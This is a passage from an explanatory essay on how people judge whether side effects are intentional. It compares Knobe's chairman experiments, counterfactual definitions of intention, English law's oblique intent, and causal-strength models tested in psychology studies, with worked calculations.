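A second experiment, with 42 people, tested whether this pattern was specific to companies or pollution. A lieutenant sends a squad to the top of a hill, knowing what will happen to the soldiers but caring only about taking the hill. In one version, the order moves them into the enemy's line of fire, and some of them die. In the other, it takes them out of the line of fire and saves them. Of those who read the first version, 77% said that he had intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, while 30% of those who read the second said that he had intentionally taken them out of it.

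These answers conflict with Malle and Knobe's five-component model as well as with the formulas. The chairman neither wants nor intends to harm the environment, so according to the model he doesn't harm it intentionally, but most people said that he did.

The result has mostly held up. FORRT's atlas of replications lists two attempts to repeat Knobe's study, both successful. One was part of *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which gave each of its studies to about half of 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. It found a somewhat larger effect than the original (a standardised difference of 1.75, compared with 1.45). However, Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, gave each of 416 Iranian students one of eight harm stories or eight help stories, with 26 students per story, and did not find the asymmetry. Both the stories and the population differed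 from Knobe's, so it is hard to know which difference mattered. The chairman story reliably produces the effect, but we can be less sure that every story of the same form does.

### "Intention" and "intentionally"

People answer differently when a question uses the noun "intention" instead of the adverb "intentionally". For *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations* (2004), Knobe asked 63 people in a Manhattan park one question each. He asked some whether the chairman intentionally harmed or helped the environment, and others whether it was the chairman's intention to harm or help it.

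| Said yes | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|
| He did it intentionally | 87% | 20% |
| It was his intention | 29% | 0% |

Knobe and Burra report in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action* that Hugh McCann asked people both questions together and found a wider gap between their answers than when the questions were asked separately. In his version, 80% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 12% said that it was the chairman's intention to do so. The gap widened even though it sounds contradictory to say that someone did a thing intentionally but had no intention of doing it.

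Knobe and Burra suspect that philosophers connect intention and intentional action so closely partly because the English words look alike. In Hindi, the adverb closest to "intentionally" is *jaan-bujhkar*, which comes from *jaan*, "to know". They translated the chairman story and gave it to 61 Hindi speakers at events held by South Asian student groups at Princeton and Yale. In the harm version, 75% said that the chairman had acted *jaan-bujhkar*, compared with 14% in the help version. Yet 80% in the harm version and 90% in the help version said that he knew what the programme would do. So the Hindi adverb follows the same pattern as the English one, although it derives from a word for knowledge. The groups were small, with about ten people in each group asked about knowledge. Students at American universities presumably also use the English word every day, which may have affected their Hindi.

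Defining "intention" is a different task from defining "intentionally". Ward and co-authors say they are defining the intention with which an agent acts, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define what an agent intends. A definition under which the chairman did not intend the harm would match most people's judgments about "intention" but conflict with most people's judgments about "intentionally".

### The test applied to the chairman

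Suppose the extra profit is worth 10 to the chairman, the environment is worth 0 to him, and starting the programme takes no effort. Then starting it is worth 10 and not starting it is worth 0. As before, we fix some of the results and calculate what not starting would then be worth.

| What we fix | Not starting is then worth | At least 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The harm | 0 | No |
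| The profit | 10 | Yes |
| Both | 10 | Yes, but the profit alone is enough |

Under the Halpern–Kleiman-Weiner definition, he intends to make the profit and does not intend to harm the environment. The Ward definition gives the same answer because this model has only one setting. The harm is a side effect, like the deaths on the aircraft.

The calculation for the help version is the same, because the two models differ only in the name of a variable that the chairman doesn't value. So no definition that uses only his utilities, his probabilities and the causal equations can separate the two cases. People respond to a difference in what they themselves think of the result.

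Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow for other people's standards in one way, by letting the reference set include the moral choice, as it did for the man who wanted to keep his shoes dry. In the chairman's case the obvious moral choice, not starting the programme, is already in the reference set. We could also add a cleaner programme that would earn 6 and do no harm. If we fix the harm, the cleaner programme is still worth only 6, less than the 10 he gets from the dirty one. If we fix the profit at 10, the cleaner programme is worth as much as the dirty one, so he still intends only the profit.

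No other addition would help. The chairman doesn't care about the harm, and nothing he values depends on it, so fixing it never changes what any option is worth to him. If a set of results that includes the harm passes the test, the same set without the harm passes too, so the minimality condition removes it. The example with the shoes worked because the man cared about his shoes.

### Welcome bonuses

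We now change one number by making the chairman slightly fond of the environment, so that helping it is worth 1 to him. The programme still takes no effort to start, so starting it is worth 11 to him in the help version.

| What we fix | Not starting is then worth | At least 11? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The help | 1 | No |
| The profit | 10 | No |
| Both | 11 | Yes |

Both results are now necessary, so by either definition he intends to help the environment. In the harm version, the same man would assign −1 to the harm. With the profit held fixed, starting the programme would be worth 9 and not starting it would be worth 10. The profit alone would therefore satisfy the definitions, and he would not intend the harm. So the definitions imply that he intends the help but not the harm, which is the reverse of what most people said about Knobe's chairman.

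That comparison isn't quite fair, because Knobe's chairman didn't care at all, and people might well be more willing to credit a chairman who cared a little. But the size of the bonus makes no difference here, so a value of 0.001 would have the same effect as a value of 1. If the chairman said, "I'm doing this for the money, though it's nice that the birds will benefit," few people would conclude that he started the programme in order to help the birds.

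The verdict also depends on how much work it takes to start the programme. If starting it involves paperwork with a disutility of 2, starting is worth 9, while not starting is worth 10 with only the profit held fixed, so he no longer counts as intending the help. It is odd that extra paperwork would change whether he intends to help the environment.

This happens because the test weighs a bonus against the drawbacks of acting and ignores how small the bonus is beside the main aim. That works well in one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's cases, a trolley problem in which the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people. They want an agent who throws the switch to count as intending to kill him as well as to save the five. The test gives that result because saving the ten would be a strong reason to throw the switch even if the five were safe. The chairman's 0.001 also counts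 as a sufficient reason, but only because starting the programme has no drawbacks for him.

One could ask instead whether he would have started the programme without the bonus. He would have, so the help would no longer count as intended. But this test would bring back the problem of Louis's second plot. Either death alone was reason enough for Louis to plant the bomb, so he would count as intending neither. A definition that handles both cases would need some measure of how much each result contributed to the decision, which both definitions lack.

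### Oblique intent

Criminal law has to take side effects into account, because otherwise the aircraft owner could answer a murder charge by saying that he only wanted the insurance money. English law therefore has the category of oblique intent, which can be enough for murder under the direction that judges give to juries. Ashton reports that the jury may not infer the necessary intention unless they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty as a result of the defendant's actions, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realised this. The American Model Penal Code has a similar category but avoids the word "intention", calling it acting "knowingly" and ranking it below acting "purposely".

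The jury direction does not cover an unreliable bomb. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the deaths are very unlikely, even though they are certain if the owner gets what he wants. A draft bill closes this gap by basing the test on what the defendant knew would happen in the ordinary course of events *if he succeeded* in his purpose.

Ashton turns both ideas into a formula that one can add to the Halpern–Kleiman-Weiner definition. Suppose that an agent does a, intending some result o. Let s be a side effect, involving none of the variables that he intends to affect, and let C be a threshold between 0 and 1. The agent *obliquely intends* s if at least one of these holds:

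(a) Pr(s if he does a) > C

(b) Pr(s and o if he does a) / Pr(o if he does a) > C

Clause (a) covers side effects that are nearly certain to follow from the action. Clause (b) covers side effects that are nearly certain if the agent succeeds. Both clauses use the agent's own probabilities, and his utilities are used only to determine what he directly intends.

If the deaths are worth −50 to the owner, as we assumed earlier, he won't plant such an unreliable bomb, because planting it is worth 0.015 × 50 = 0.75 and shopping is worth 1. Suppose instead that the deaths are worth only −20 to him. Planting the bomb is then worth 0.015 × 80 = 1.2, so he plants it. The probability of the deaths is 0.015, which is far too low for clause (a) at any sensible threshold. But whenever the insurers pay, the aircraft has exploded and everyone on board has died, so the ratio in clause (b) is 0.015 / 0.015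 = 1, and he obliquely intends the deaths whatever the threshold. His low chance of success doesn't excuse him, just as it doesn't excuse the assassin who fires from too far away.

The formula counts some things as obliquely intended that it shouldn't. Ashton remarks that the owner also obliquely intends not to go shopping, which is strange but harmless. More seriously, clause (a) doesn't require the action to make any difference. If the owner is sure it will rain tomorrow, and the model has a variable for rain, the formula implies that he obliquely intends the rain. The jury direction avoids this problem with the words "as a result of", and the formula could avoid it by requiring s to be less likely under some alternative action.

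The legal scholar J. C. Smith proposed another exception, which Ashton discusses in his longer paper on intent. Smith wanted the definition to say that nobody obliquely intends a result that it is his purpose to avoid. For example, a father throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause grievous injuries and that the fire would otherwise kill the child. Ashton's formula only partly includes this exception, by ruling out side effects that involve a variable the agent intends to affect. The father intends the child to survive, so he can't obliquely intend the child's death. But if the model has a separate variable for the child's injuries, he still obliquely intends those.

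The harm is certain to follow if the chairman starts the programme, so clause (a) holds and he obliquely intends it, whether or not he cares about it. This agrees with the 82% in Knobe's first experiment who said that he harmed intentionally. But the help is equally certain in the other version, so he obliquely intends that too, although only 23% said that he helped intentionally. Adding oblique intent changes the formula's result from unintentional to intentional in both versions, so it matches the majority in only one version either way.

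Courts do not face this difficulty because they apply the definition of oblique intent only to harms. The definition therefore does not have to specify that the side effect is bad.

### Concept or bias?

*The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, sorts the explanations by whether they appeal to people's concept of intentional action. Knobe holds that moral evaluation is part of that concept. If he is right, a definition without any moral term can't capture what people mean by "intentionally". But if something other than the concept leads people to call the side effect intentional in the harm version, a definition may reasonably ignore that influence.

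Adams and Steadman suggest that people say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally because, in conversation, saying that he did *not* would imply that he wasn't to blame. Knobe tested this with a sentence that leaves out the word "intentionally". People normally use "in order to" only of intentional acts. If a man trips on his way to the refrigerator, nobody says that he tripped in order to get a beer. Knobe therefore asked 77 people how the sentence "The chairman harmed the environment in order to increase profits" sounded, on a scale from −3 (wrong) to +3 (right). The average was +0.6, compared with −1 for the same sentence with "helped" in place of "harmed". The difference is in the direction that Knobe predicted, but +0.6 is a low score for something that over 80% of people call intentional.

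If people say "intentionally" only to express blame, they should stop once they can express blame another way. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood (2021) gave participants a statement that the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally, but did so knowingly, was morally responsible and deserved blame. People tended to agree with it, which seemed to show that they had never really thought the harm was intentional. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler object in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* that participants may have accepted the whole statement because it was their only way of blaming him.

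In a first study to check this, 67 people ranked four statements, which covered every combination of intentional or not and responsible or not. About 52% ranked "intentionally, and responsible" first, and 21% ranked "not intentionally, but responsible" first. Both statements blame the chairman, so people who only wanted to blame him could have chosen the one that said he did not act intentionally. In a second study, with 250 people, the ratings barely changed when participants saw all four statements together instead of one alone. The samples were modest and consisted of people who had answered an advertisement for a free personality test, but the results count against the conversational explanation.

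Malle and Nelson attribute these judgements to emotion. Anger at someone who has done harm can bias people towards seeing his behaviour as intentional, as happens when couples fight. They may assume by default that he had a malevolent desire. But Knobe and Burra ask why the same anger doesn't affect how people use the noun "intention". If people assumed that the chairman wanted to harm the environment, more than 29% should have said that harming it was his intention.

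Malle and Nelson themselves discuss a case that is also awkward for a simple version of their view. A Mrs Hyam poured petrol into another woman's letter box and lit it, and the fire killed the woman's two daughters. She claimed that she had only wanted to frighten the mother and had never thought that anyone might die. Twenty groups of students discussed a version of the case, and 16 concluded that she had not killed the girls intentionally. The result was far worse than anything the chairman did, so anger alone evidently isn't enough to make people call a side effect intentional. If the students believed her, she lacked foresight. Ashton's formula gives the same result as the 16 groups, because Hyam assigned the deaths a low probability.

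Some critics attribute these judgements to the story that participants read. Lymer and Blomberg (2019), in *Experimental Philosophy, Ethnomethodology, and Intentional Action*, argue that Knobe interpreted his results through an abstract version of the story, in which the chairman foresees "some effect x", and that this differs significantly from what participants read. In the harm version, the vice-president says that the programme will increase profits, "*but* it will also harm the environment", whereas in the help version it will increase profits, "*and* it will also help". The first sounds like an objection that the chairman overrules, while the second gives him nothing to overrule. People may therefore think that he made a decision about the harm but not about the help, which would bring the harm case closer to the ordinary components of intentional action than it first appears. McGuire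 (2014) goes further and argues that people may use the word "intentional" in this way only when answering hypothetical thought experiments.

The conversational explanation now looks weak, and the emotional one has trouble explaining why people use "intention" differently from "intentionally". The safest reading seems to be that many people, for whatever reason, use "intentionally" to cover foreseen harm but mostly don't use "intention" that way. A definition of what an agent intends can therefore leave out the chairman's harm without contradicting them, but a definition of acting intentionally would contradict them by leaving it out.

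Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention lacks the asymmetry, but their formulas for blame and praise have it, because only praise requires the agent to have intended the result. Starting the programme raises the probability of harm from 0 to 1, so, ignoring costs, the chairman is fully to blame for the harm. He gets no praise for the help because he didn't intend it. Knobe's participants judged similarly. Across his first two experiments, their ratings averaged 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and those who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the side effect intentional.

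So one could say that an agent brings about a result intentionally if he intends it, or if he obliquely intends it and is to blame for it. This rule fits the chairman, the lieutenant and Mrs Hyam. But somebody other than the agent has to decide which results are bad, because his epistemic state doesn't specify this. The rule would also be of little use to a jury, which works out how far a man is to blame by first asking whether he acted intentionally.

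## How well do causal models predict people's judgments?

We wrote the rule about oblique intent and blame after seeing how people had judged the cases it was meant to fit. Predicting judgments that nobody has collected yet is a harder test, and psychologists have tested several causal models this way. Some of these models infer from an action what the agent wanted and intended, while others determine whether the result happened because of what the agent wanted.

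### Working backwards from an action

When we applied the definitions to the trolley problem, we knew the agent's utilities, but someone who reads about a man called Hank throwing the switch has to infer them from what he did. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model this inference with Bayes' rule. The observer starts with some idea of how common different sets of desires are, and estimates how likely Hank would be to throw the switch given each set. The node-removal test gives Hank's intention for each set, so the observer can work out how probable it is that Hank intended to kill.

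Suppose 5% of people would want the victims on the side track dead and would certainly throw the switch. Everyone else throws it with probability 0.95 if that saves five people and kills one, but only 0.1 if it saves one and kills two. If Hank throws it to save five, the probability that he wanted to kill is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.05

If he saves one and kills two, it is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.34

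The act is the same, but in the second case a good motive explains it badly, so a bad one becomes more likely.

The model then predicts whether people will find the act permissible. The researchers gave a weight of 80% to the probability of an intention to harm and 20% to the difference between lives saved and lives lost. The two cases above score about 0.83 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people online and varied who was on each track, using 11 combinations of one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank threw it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he threw it in order not to kill those on the main track. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97. In every combination, people were more willing to say that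 Hank acted in order to save than in order to kill. They were most willing to say that he acted in order to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when the victim was his brother.

The answers about permissibility are only indirect evidence about intention. People may disapprove of killing two to save one because more people die than are saved, whatever they think Hank intended, and the model also gives some weight to the numbers. The "in order to" questions are more direct and come close to what the formal definitions are meant to capture, which is the intention with which someone acts.

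But the experiment hardly tests the counterfactual part of the model. On an ordinary side track, the victim's death doesn't help to save anyone, so Hank has no reason to aim at it unless he wants it for its own sake. A much simpler rule, that he intended the death if he wanted it, would give nearly the same predictions. To separate the model from this rule, the researchers needed a case where the agent's means is something he doesn't want for its own sake, such as the collision on the loop track. For the loop, they relied on published findings about permissibility, which, as we saw, don't show whether people think the agent intended the man's death.

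The 0.97 also needs some caution because the model has several free parameters, which the researchers can adjust to fit the answers. One sets the value of a brother at 30 strangers. But a version with three of the five main parameters still reached 0.95, so the fit doesn't depend on adjusting all of them.

Sloman, Fernbach and Ewing (2012), in *A Causal Model of Intentionality Judgment*, had already used inference about desires to explain why people judge harmful and helpful side effects differently. Their model is a Bayesian network (a graph of variables linked by probabilities) that relates mental states, actions and consequences. An observer can use it to infer someone's desire from what they did, or to predict it from their character and disposition.

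The chairman case illustrates the inference from action to desire. Suppose half of all chairmen mind harming the environment, and that those who mind would start a profitable but harmful programme one time in five, while the rest would always start it. Once we learn that this chairman started it, the probability that he doesn't mind rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. In the help version, both kinds of chairman would start the programme, so learning that he started it doesn't change the probability of either attitude.

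Sloman and colleagues predicted that people would make this kind of inference only if they knew the agent's main objective, and three experiments supported the prediction. They report that the network fits judgments of intentionality "reasonably well". That is a more modest fit than 0.97, but the network has no free parameters, so there was less room to adjust it to people's answers.

### Did it happen because he wanted it?

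In *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, Tadeg Quillien and Tamsin German (2021) propose that people think an agent did something intentionally if the agent's attitude towards it caused it to happen in the usual way. Usually, an agent's attitudes and beliefs determine how good each action looks to the agent, who then chooses one. "Attitude" here covers indifference and dislike as well as desire.

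Causal-model definitions of intention need the condition on how the agent's desire causes the outcome to handle cases like that of a king whose advisers read his brain with a sensor, discover that he would favour a bridge, and build it without asking him. The bridge exists because the king wanted one, but he didn't build it intentionally, because he never decided to build it.

Causation comes in degrees on this account. After a forest fire, people cite the lit match and not the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. Quillien, in *When do we think that X caused Y?* (2020), offers a measure of how strong a cause seems. To calculate it,

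1. imagine many ways things might have gone, with likelier ones appearing more often;
2. in each of these worlds, change the cause C and see how much the effect E changes;
3. average the ratio of these changes, and rescale it by how much each variable varies across the imagined worlds.

As a formula,

strength = average of (change in E / change in C) × (standard deviation of C / standard deviation of E)

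This score is the correlation between C and E across the imagined worlds if nothing affects both and E doesn't affect C. Oxygen gets a low score because most imagined forests contain oxygen and aren't on fire.

We can apply this to the novice at darts who has a 0.02 chance of hitting the target when he throws. Let C = 1 if he wants to hit it, in which case he throws, and C = 0 if he doesn't, in which case he puts the dart down. Suppose he wants to hit it in half of the imagined worlds. A variable that equals 1 with probability q has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 for his desire. He hits the target in 1% of all the worlds, so the standard deviation of the result is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.0995. Wanting to hit the target raises his chance of a hit by 0.02 on average, so the strength is

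0.02 × 0.5 / 0.0995 = 0.10

The same calculation works for the expert and for David, who tossed a coin to decide about the movie. For David, we compare wanting tails with not caring how the coin lands, since his friends expect him to toss it in both cases.

| | Chance of the result if he wants it | If he doesn't | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice at darts | 0.02 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Expert at darts | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
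| David without the skill | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| David with the skill | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The measure ranks unskilled David below the novice despite his much better odds, and so did the students' answers.

The formal definitions depend on whether the choice would change if the result were fixed, which is why they treated the two dart players alike. Quillien and German instead ask whether the result would change if the attitude were different. The chance of success then directly affects the answer, which is a matter of degree.

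Their account also differs on the chairman. Suppose people imagine, equally often, a chairman who doesn't care about the environment and one who cares enough to refuse any harmful programme. Suppose too that the board blocks the programme one time in ten. In the harm version, the environment suffers with probability 0.9 if the chairman doesn't care and never if he does. These are the expert's numbers, so the strength is 0.90. In the help version, both chairmen start the programme, so changing the attitude doesn't affect the outcome and the strength is 0.

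Morality affects this calculation by influencing which alternatives people imagine. Earlier work suggests that people more readily imagine what is normal, meaning either what usually happens or what ought to happen. A chairman ought to care about the environment, so people easily imagine one who does. If they imagined a caring chairman in only 5% of worlds, the strength in the harm version would fall to about 0.56. If they imagined a chairman who *hated* the environment, the results for the two versions would be reversed, because he would refuse the helpful programme and start the harmful one.

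Quillien and German gave the two versions to 198 people, who rated from 1 to 9 whether the chairman's not caring about the environment caused the result, and then whether he brought it about intentionally.

| | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|
| His not caring caused it | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| He did it intentionally | 7.3 | 3.1 |

The ratings follow the predicted pattern, but the rating of 4.4 is well above the bottom of the scale, where our calculation would put it. The wording may also have exaggerated the difference between the versions. People may have rejected the sentence partly because it sounds odd to say that someone's *not caring* about the environment caused it to be *helped*.

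### Harder tests

People's judgments of intentionality could closely follow their judgments of causation in easy cases without one explaining the other. Quillien and German first gave 195 people 19 sentences about a woman called Anne, adapted from Malle and Knobe's Study 1. Half rated how intentional each behaviour was, and the others rated how much it depended on whether Anne wanted it to happen. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.96. However, the behaviours ranged from sweating to inviting a friend to lunch, and almost any measure connected with choice would probably separate those two.

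Their second experiment used a variant of Chisholm's case. Alice is driving to buy a gun to kill Bob with when he steps into the road. In one version she recognises him and accelerates, and in the other she doesn't recognise him and brakes too late. Among 201 participants, the average rating for "Alice intentionally killed Bob" was 6.8 out of 7 in the first version and 2.8 in the second. The ratings for whether her desire caused his death were 6.2 and 3.5. They attribute the low rating for intentional killing in the second version to the coincidence that Bob crossed just then. But in that version Alice also doesn't know whom she is hitting and is trying to stop, so Malle and Knobe's five-component model predicts the low rating just as well.

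The third experiment tests the five-component model more directly by describing agents who expect to fail. One story is about the bowler who thinks the pins are far too heavy. In another, a disgruntled worker presses a button to shut down a reactor although he knows he lacks the necessary key card, and the reactor shuts down because the engineers forgot to install that safety feature. In the last, a gunman realises he hasn't loaded his rifle, pulls the trigger anyway to vent his anger, and kills his victim with a bullet left over from practice. Across the stories, people gave low ratings for the agent's belief that he would succeed (2.2 out of 7) and much higher ratings for intentionality (4.6).

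The gunman's case is also awkward for the causal account. Quillien and German say that an agent must think there is some chance of the result, because otherwise his attitude to it couldn't affect his choice. But the gunman in the story is convinced that shooting will have no effect. They suggest that most people wouldn't point even an unloaded rifle at someone and fire, so doing it shows how little he values her life. That is plausible if he has some doubt, but if he has none, neither their account nor the formal definitions explain why anyone would say he killed her intentionally. The experiment was also small, with 66 people divided among the three stories.

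The most revealing experiment uses a story about a university committee. Mr A almost always votes to approve requests for funding, and Mr B almost always votes against them. One day both vote to buy a professor new computers. In one version of the story, a request needs both votes to pass, and in the other, a single vote is enough.

Suppose each man votes yes exactly when he wants the request to succeed, which is 90% of the time for Mr A and 10% for Mr B. If a request needs both votes, it succeeds in 9% of the imagined worlds, and Mr B's vote usually decides the outcome because Mr A usually votes yes. If one vote is enough, Mr B's rarely matters. The calculation gives these strengths, shown beside 133 participants' average ratings for "intentionally gave Professor Smith new computers".

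| | Strength, Mr A | Strength, Mr B | Rating, Mr A | Rating, Mr B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both votes needed | 0.10 | 0.94 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| One vote enough | 0.94 | 0.10 | 5.4 | 4.8 |

The ratings change in the predicted direction, which would be hard to explain if the account were entirely wrong. Participants also said that Mr B's vote was more informative than Mr A's about how much the voter cared, whichever rule the committee followed. So inferring the voter's desires from his vote, which is one part of Sloman and colleagues' explanation of side effects, can't by itself account for the reversal. The 2018 definition can't either, because on that definition, if both men want the professor to have the computers and voting takes no effort, both intend her to get them under either rule.

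However, a ninefold difference in causal strength goes with a difference of only about half a point on the seven-point rating scale. Something besides causal strength must keep all four ratings high, perhaps that both men chose to vote yes. About a third of the people recruited failed the attention or comprehension checks, so the results come from the more careful readers.

In their last experiment, Quillien and German tried to separate judgments of causation from judgments of intentionality. An office building cools a room whenever a chip in an employee's head registers that he would like it cooler. In one version he has to make a mental request, and in the other the chip detects his preference without any request. Among 263 participants, the average ratings for causation and intentionality were almost identical when he made a request (5.2 and 5.3 out of 7). When the chip detected his preference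 without a request, causation stayed fairly high at 4.6 but intentionality fell to 3.2. People therefore seem to care whether the result came about through a choice, as the condition about the usual route requires. The gap also makes it less likely that participants had been treating the causal question as another way of asking about intention.

### Why lucky successes get low ratings

Quillien's later work on luck adds that the desire must be a *robust* cause of the result, meaning that it would still have led to the result in slightly different circumstances. The novice marksman's wild shot would have missed if his hand had slipped a little further, so people say he hit the target because he was lucky, not because he wanted to.

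For his first study, Quillien gave 198 people Knobe's stories, in which an expert or an unskilled rifleman hits a target or kills his aunt. Lack of skill lowered ratings of both intentionality and causation, but much less when the victim was the aunt. Causal judgments thus showed the same surprising pattern as judgments of intentionality. But Quillien and German concede that the measure of causal strength makes no clear prediction about the unskilled murderer. His desire to kill is abnormal, which should make it seem a stronger cause, while the luck of the shot should make it seem a weaker one, and the measure doesn't settle which effect is larger. It gives the right answer only on the assumption that people mostly imagine the rifleman not wanting to kill his aunt.

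The evidence differs for the model's two claims. The first is that people call a result intentional to the extent that they think the agent's attitude caused it. Across the 12 conditions of Quillien's three studies on luck, average ratings of causation and intentionality correlated at 0.98. The second is that the formula correctly predicts people's judgments of causation. Quillien tested it on published ratings of a casino game in which a player draws a ball from each of two boxes. When the player needed the right ball from both boxes to win, the predictions of the formula's best version correlated with the ratings at 0.89. When one right ball was enough, the correlation was only a little over 0.6, no better than for some rival formulas.

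The formula also gives little weight to what actually happened. In Quillien's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's gets a positive score too, because in other possible worlds his rock would have made the difference. If two people shoot at the same victim, the one whose bullet arrives too late would likewise get a positive score for the death.

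Luck can also affect judgments when skill plays no part. In earlier experiments that Quillien discusses, children want a pink gumball from a machine that dispenses one at random. People are more likely to say that a girl got a pink one intentionally if her machine contains mostly pink gumballs, and also if she could have used another machine that contains mostly grey ones. Suppose 90% of the gumballs in her machine are pink, compared with 10% in the other. If she could use only her machine, she would have used it even if she had wanted grey, so her preference has a strength of 0. If she could choose either machine, her chance of getting a pink one would be 0.9 if she wanted pink and 0.1 if she wanted grey, so her preference has a strength of 0.8.

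A further study with 142 people varied what a girl called Liz knew and whether a gumball machine worked properly. Liz wants a green gumball and presses a button marked "G". Either she knows that this selects the container with mostly green gumballs, or she doesn't know what the buttons do and presses one at random. The machine either works properly or, because of a mix-up, draws from the mostly purple container. She gets a green gumball in every version. Ratings of intentionality were higher when she knew what the buttons did (4.9 against 2.9 out of 7) and when the machine worked properly (4.7 against 3.1). As Quillien had predicted, the mix-up lowered ratings more when she knew what the buttons did. When she chose at random, the result depended little on what she wanted, whether or not the machine worked properly.

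This is hard to reconcile with any definition based only on the agent's mental states. Liz has the same desires, beliefs and reasons whether or not the machine goes wrong after she presses the button, so by the 2018 definition she intends the same things in both cases. People evidently require more than that before they say someone did something "intentionally".

Quillien also compared causation with two other explanations of the effect of luck. One is that people ask whether the agent knows how to bring about the result, and the other is that they ask whether the action made the result more likely. In the study of Liz, ratings of causation alone accounted for 57% of the variation in intentionality ratings, while ratings of know-how and probability together accounted for 44%. Still, across the three studies, causation seemed to account for only about half to two thirds of the effect of changing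 the stories, and Quillien warns that this kind of analysis can't establish what causes what. Judgments of causation and intentionality might both depend on something else, such as which alternatives people regard as relevant.

### The means and the end

The causal account and the formal definitions differ most clearly on a story from the literature on luck. Joan can pull a lever that shoots an arrow down one of ten paths at random. She wants to kill Bill, who is standing on path eight. She pulls the lever, the arrow goes down path eight, and Bill dies.

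Suppose Bill's death is worth 100 to Joan and pulling the lever is worth −1. Pulling it is then worth 10 − 1 = 9, because Bill dies one time in ten. If she left the lever alone but the arrow still took whatever path it would have taken had she pulled it, the result would be worth 10, because Bill would still die one time in ten. The result would also be worth 10 if we fixed only whether Bill dies. The arrow's path and Bill's death therefore each pass the test alone. Since path eight is the best path for her, by the 2018 definition she intends both to send the arrow down path eight and to kill Bill.

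Most people distinguish between Joan intentionally killing Bill and Joan intentionally making the arrow go down path eight. In Quillien's second study, with 673 participants, the average ratings for these were 6.0 and 2.6 out of 7. Ratings of causation showed a similar gap, at 5.4 and 2.7. Quillien explains the difference by what would have happened if Joan had wanted something else. If she hadn't wanted to kill Bill, she wouldn't have touched the lever. If the only change had been that she wanted the arrow to take path three, she would have pulled the same lever, and the arrow might still have gone down path eight.

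The explanation should also work for innocent stories, but one such story is a problem for it. Sally presses a button on a game show, the machine happens to draw a green ball, and she wins a car. People rated winning the car as slightly more intentional than getting the green ball (2.7 against 2.2), but rated the two results equally for causation. Quillien reports that Varghese and Henne (2025) found the same mismatch, and he accepts that at least part of the gap between means and ends may have another source. Pavese and Henne (2023) think the source is know-how. In Quillien's data, people were more willing to say that Sally knew how to win the car than that she knew how to get a green ball.

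Shepard and Wolff (2013), in *Intentionality, evaluative judgments, and Causal Structure*, argue that causal structure explains why people more often call bad results intentional than good ones. In their first experiment, they found that people associate actions leading to bad outcomes with negative social pressure. The chairman has such pressure to overcome in the harm version, as Lymer and Blomberg suggested from the wording of the story, but not in the help version. So even researchers who agree that causation matters disagree about which causes people consider.

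### What nobody has tested

The causal account improves on the formal definitions' treatment of control, but not of commitment. It applies only to results that have already occurred, so Nora's friends can't use it in March to work out whether she has decided to walk to the hut. It also can't distinguish Nora from Owen once both have arrived, since both got there because they wanted to.

Quillien and German's account is less clear about actions people don't notice they are doing. When Ruth's elbow hit the switch, the room would have gone dark whether or not she wanted it to. Her desire therefore has a causal strength of 0, and the account rightly implies that she didn't turn off the lamp intentionally. But suppose Ruth dislikes a colleague and, without noticing, speaks so quietly in meetings that he can't follow. He misses what she says because she would like him to. On the account, whether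 she does this intentionally depends on whether the usual route from attitude to action includes noticing what one is doing, which Quillien and German don't specify. None of the experiments described here varied awareness on its own. Their story about Alice comes closest, but it simultaneously changed what she knew, what she was trying to do and how the death came about.

Nobody appears to have tested the components of the 2018 or 2024 definition separately against ordinary people's judgments. The 2015 trolley experiment used an earlier definition that both build on, and only in cases where the counterfactual test made little difference. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, like Ward and co-authors, mostly check their definitions against examples where they expect readers to agree with their answers.

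Such a test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could tell one group that Louis wants only Rufus dead and another that he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, then ask whether he planted the bomb in order to kill Sibella. They could describe the surgeon whose patient gets ten more years instead of a cure, and ask whether she intended that outcome. They could also vary how much a chairman likes birds, to see whether people count even a tiny bonus as one of his aims.

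The wording of the question would matter as much as the stories. Quillien asked whether Joan *intentionally* made the arrow go down path eight, and most people thought she didn't. He didn't ask whether she pulled the lever *in order to* send it there. If people said yes to that, the formal definition would be right about her aim, and the low rating for "intentionally" would reflect only her lack of control over the arrow. If they said no, the definition would be wrong even about her aim.
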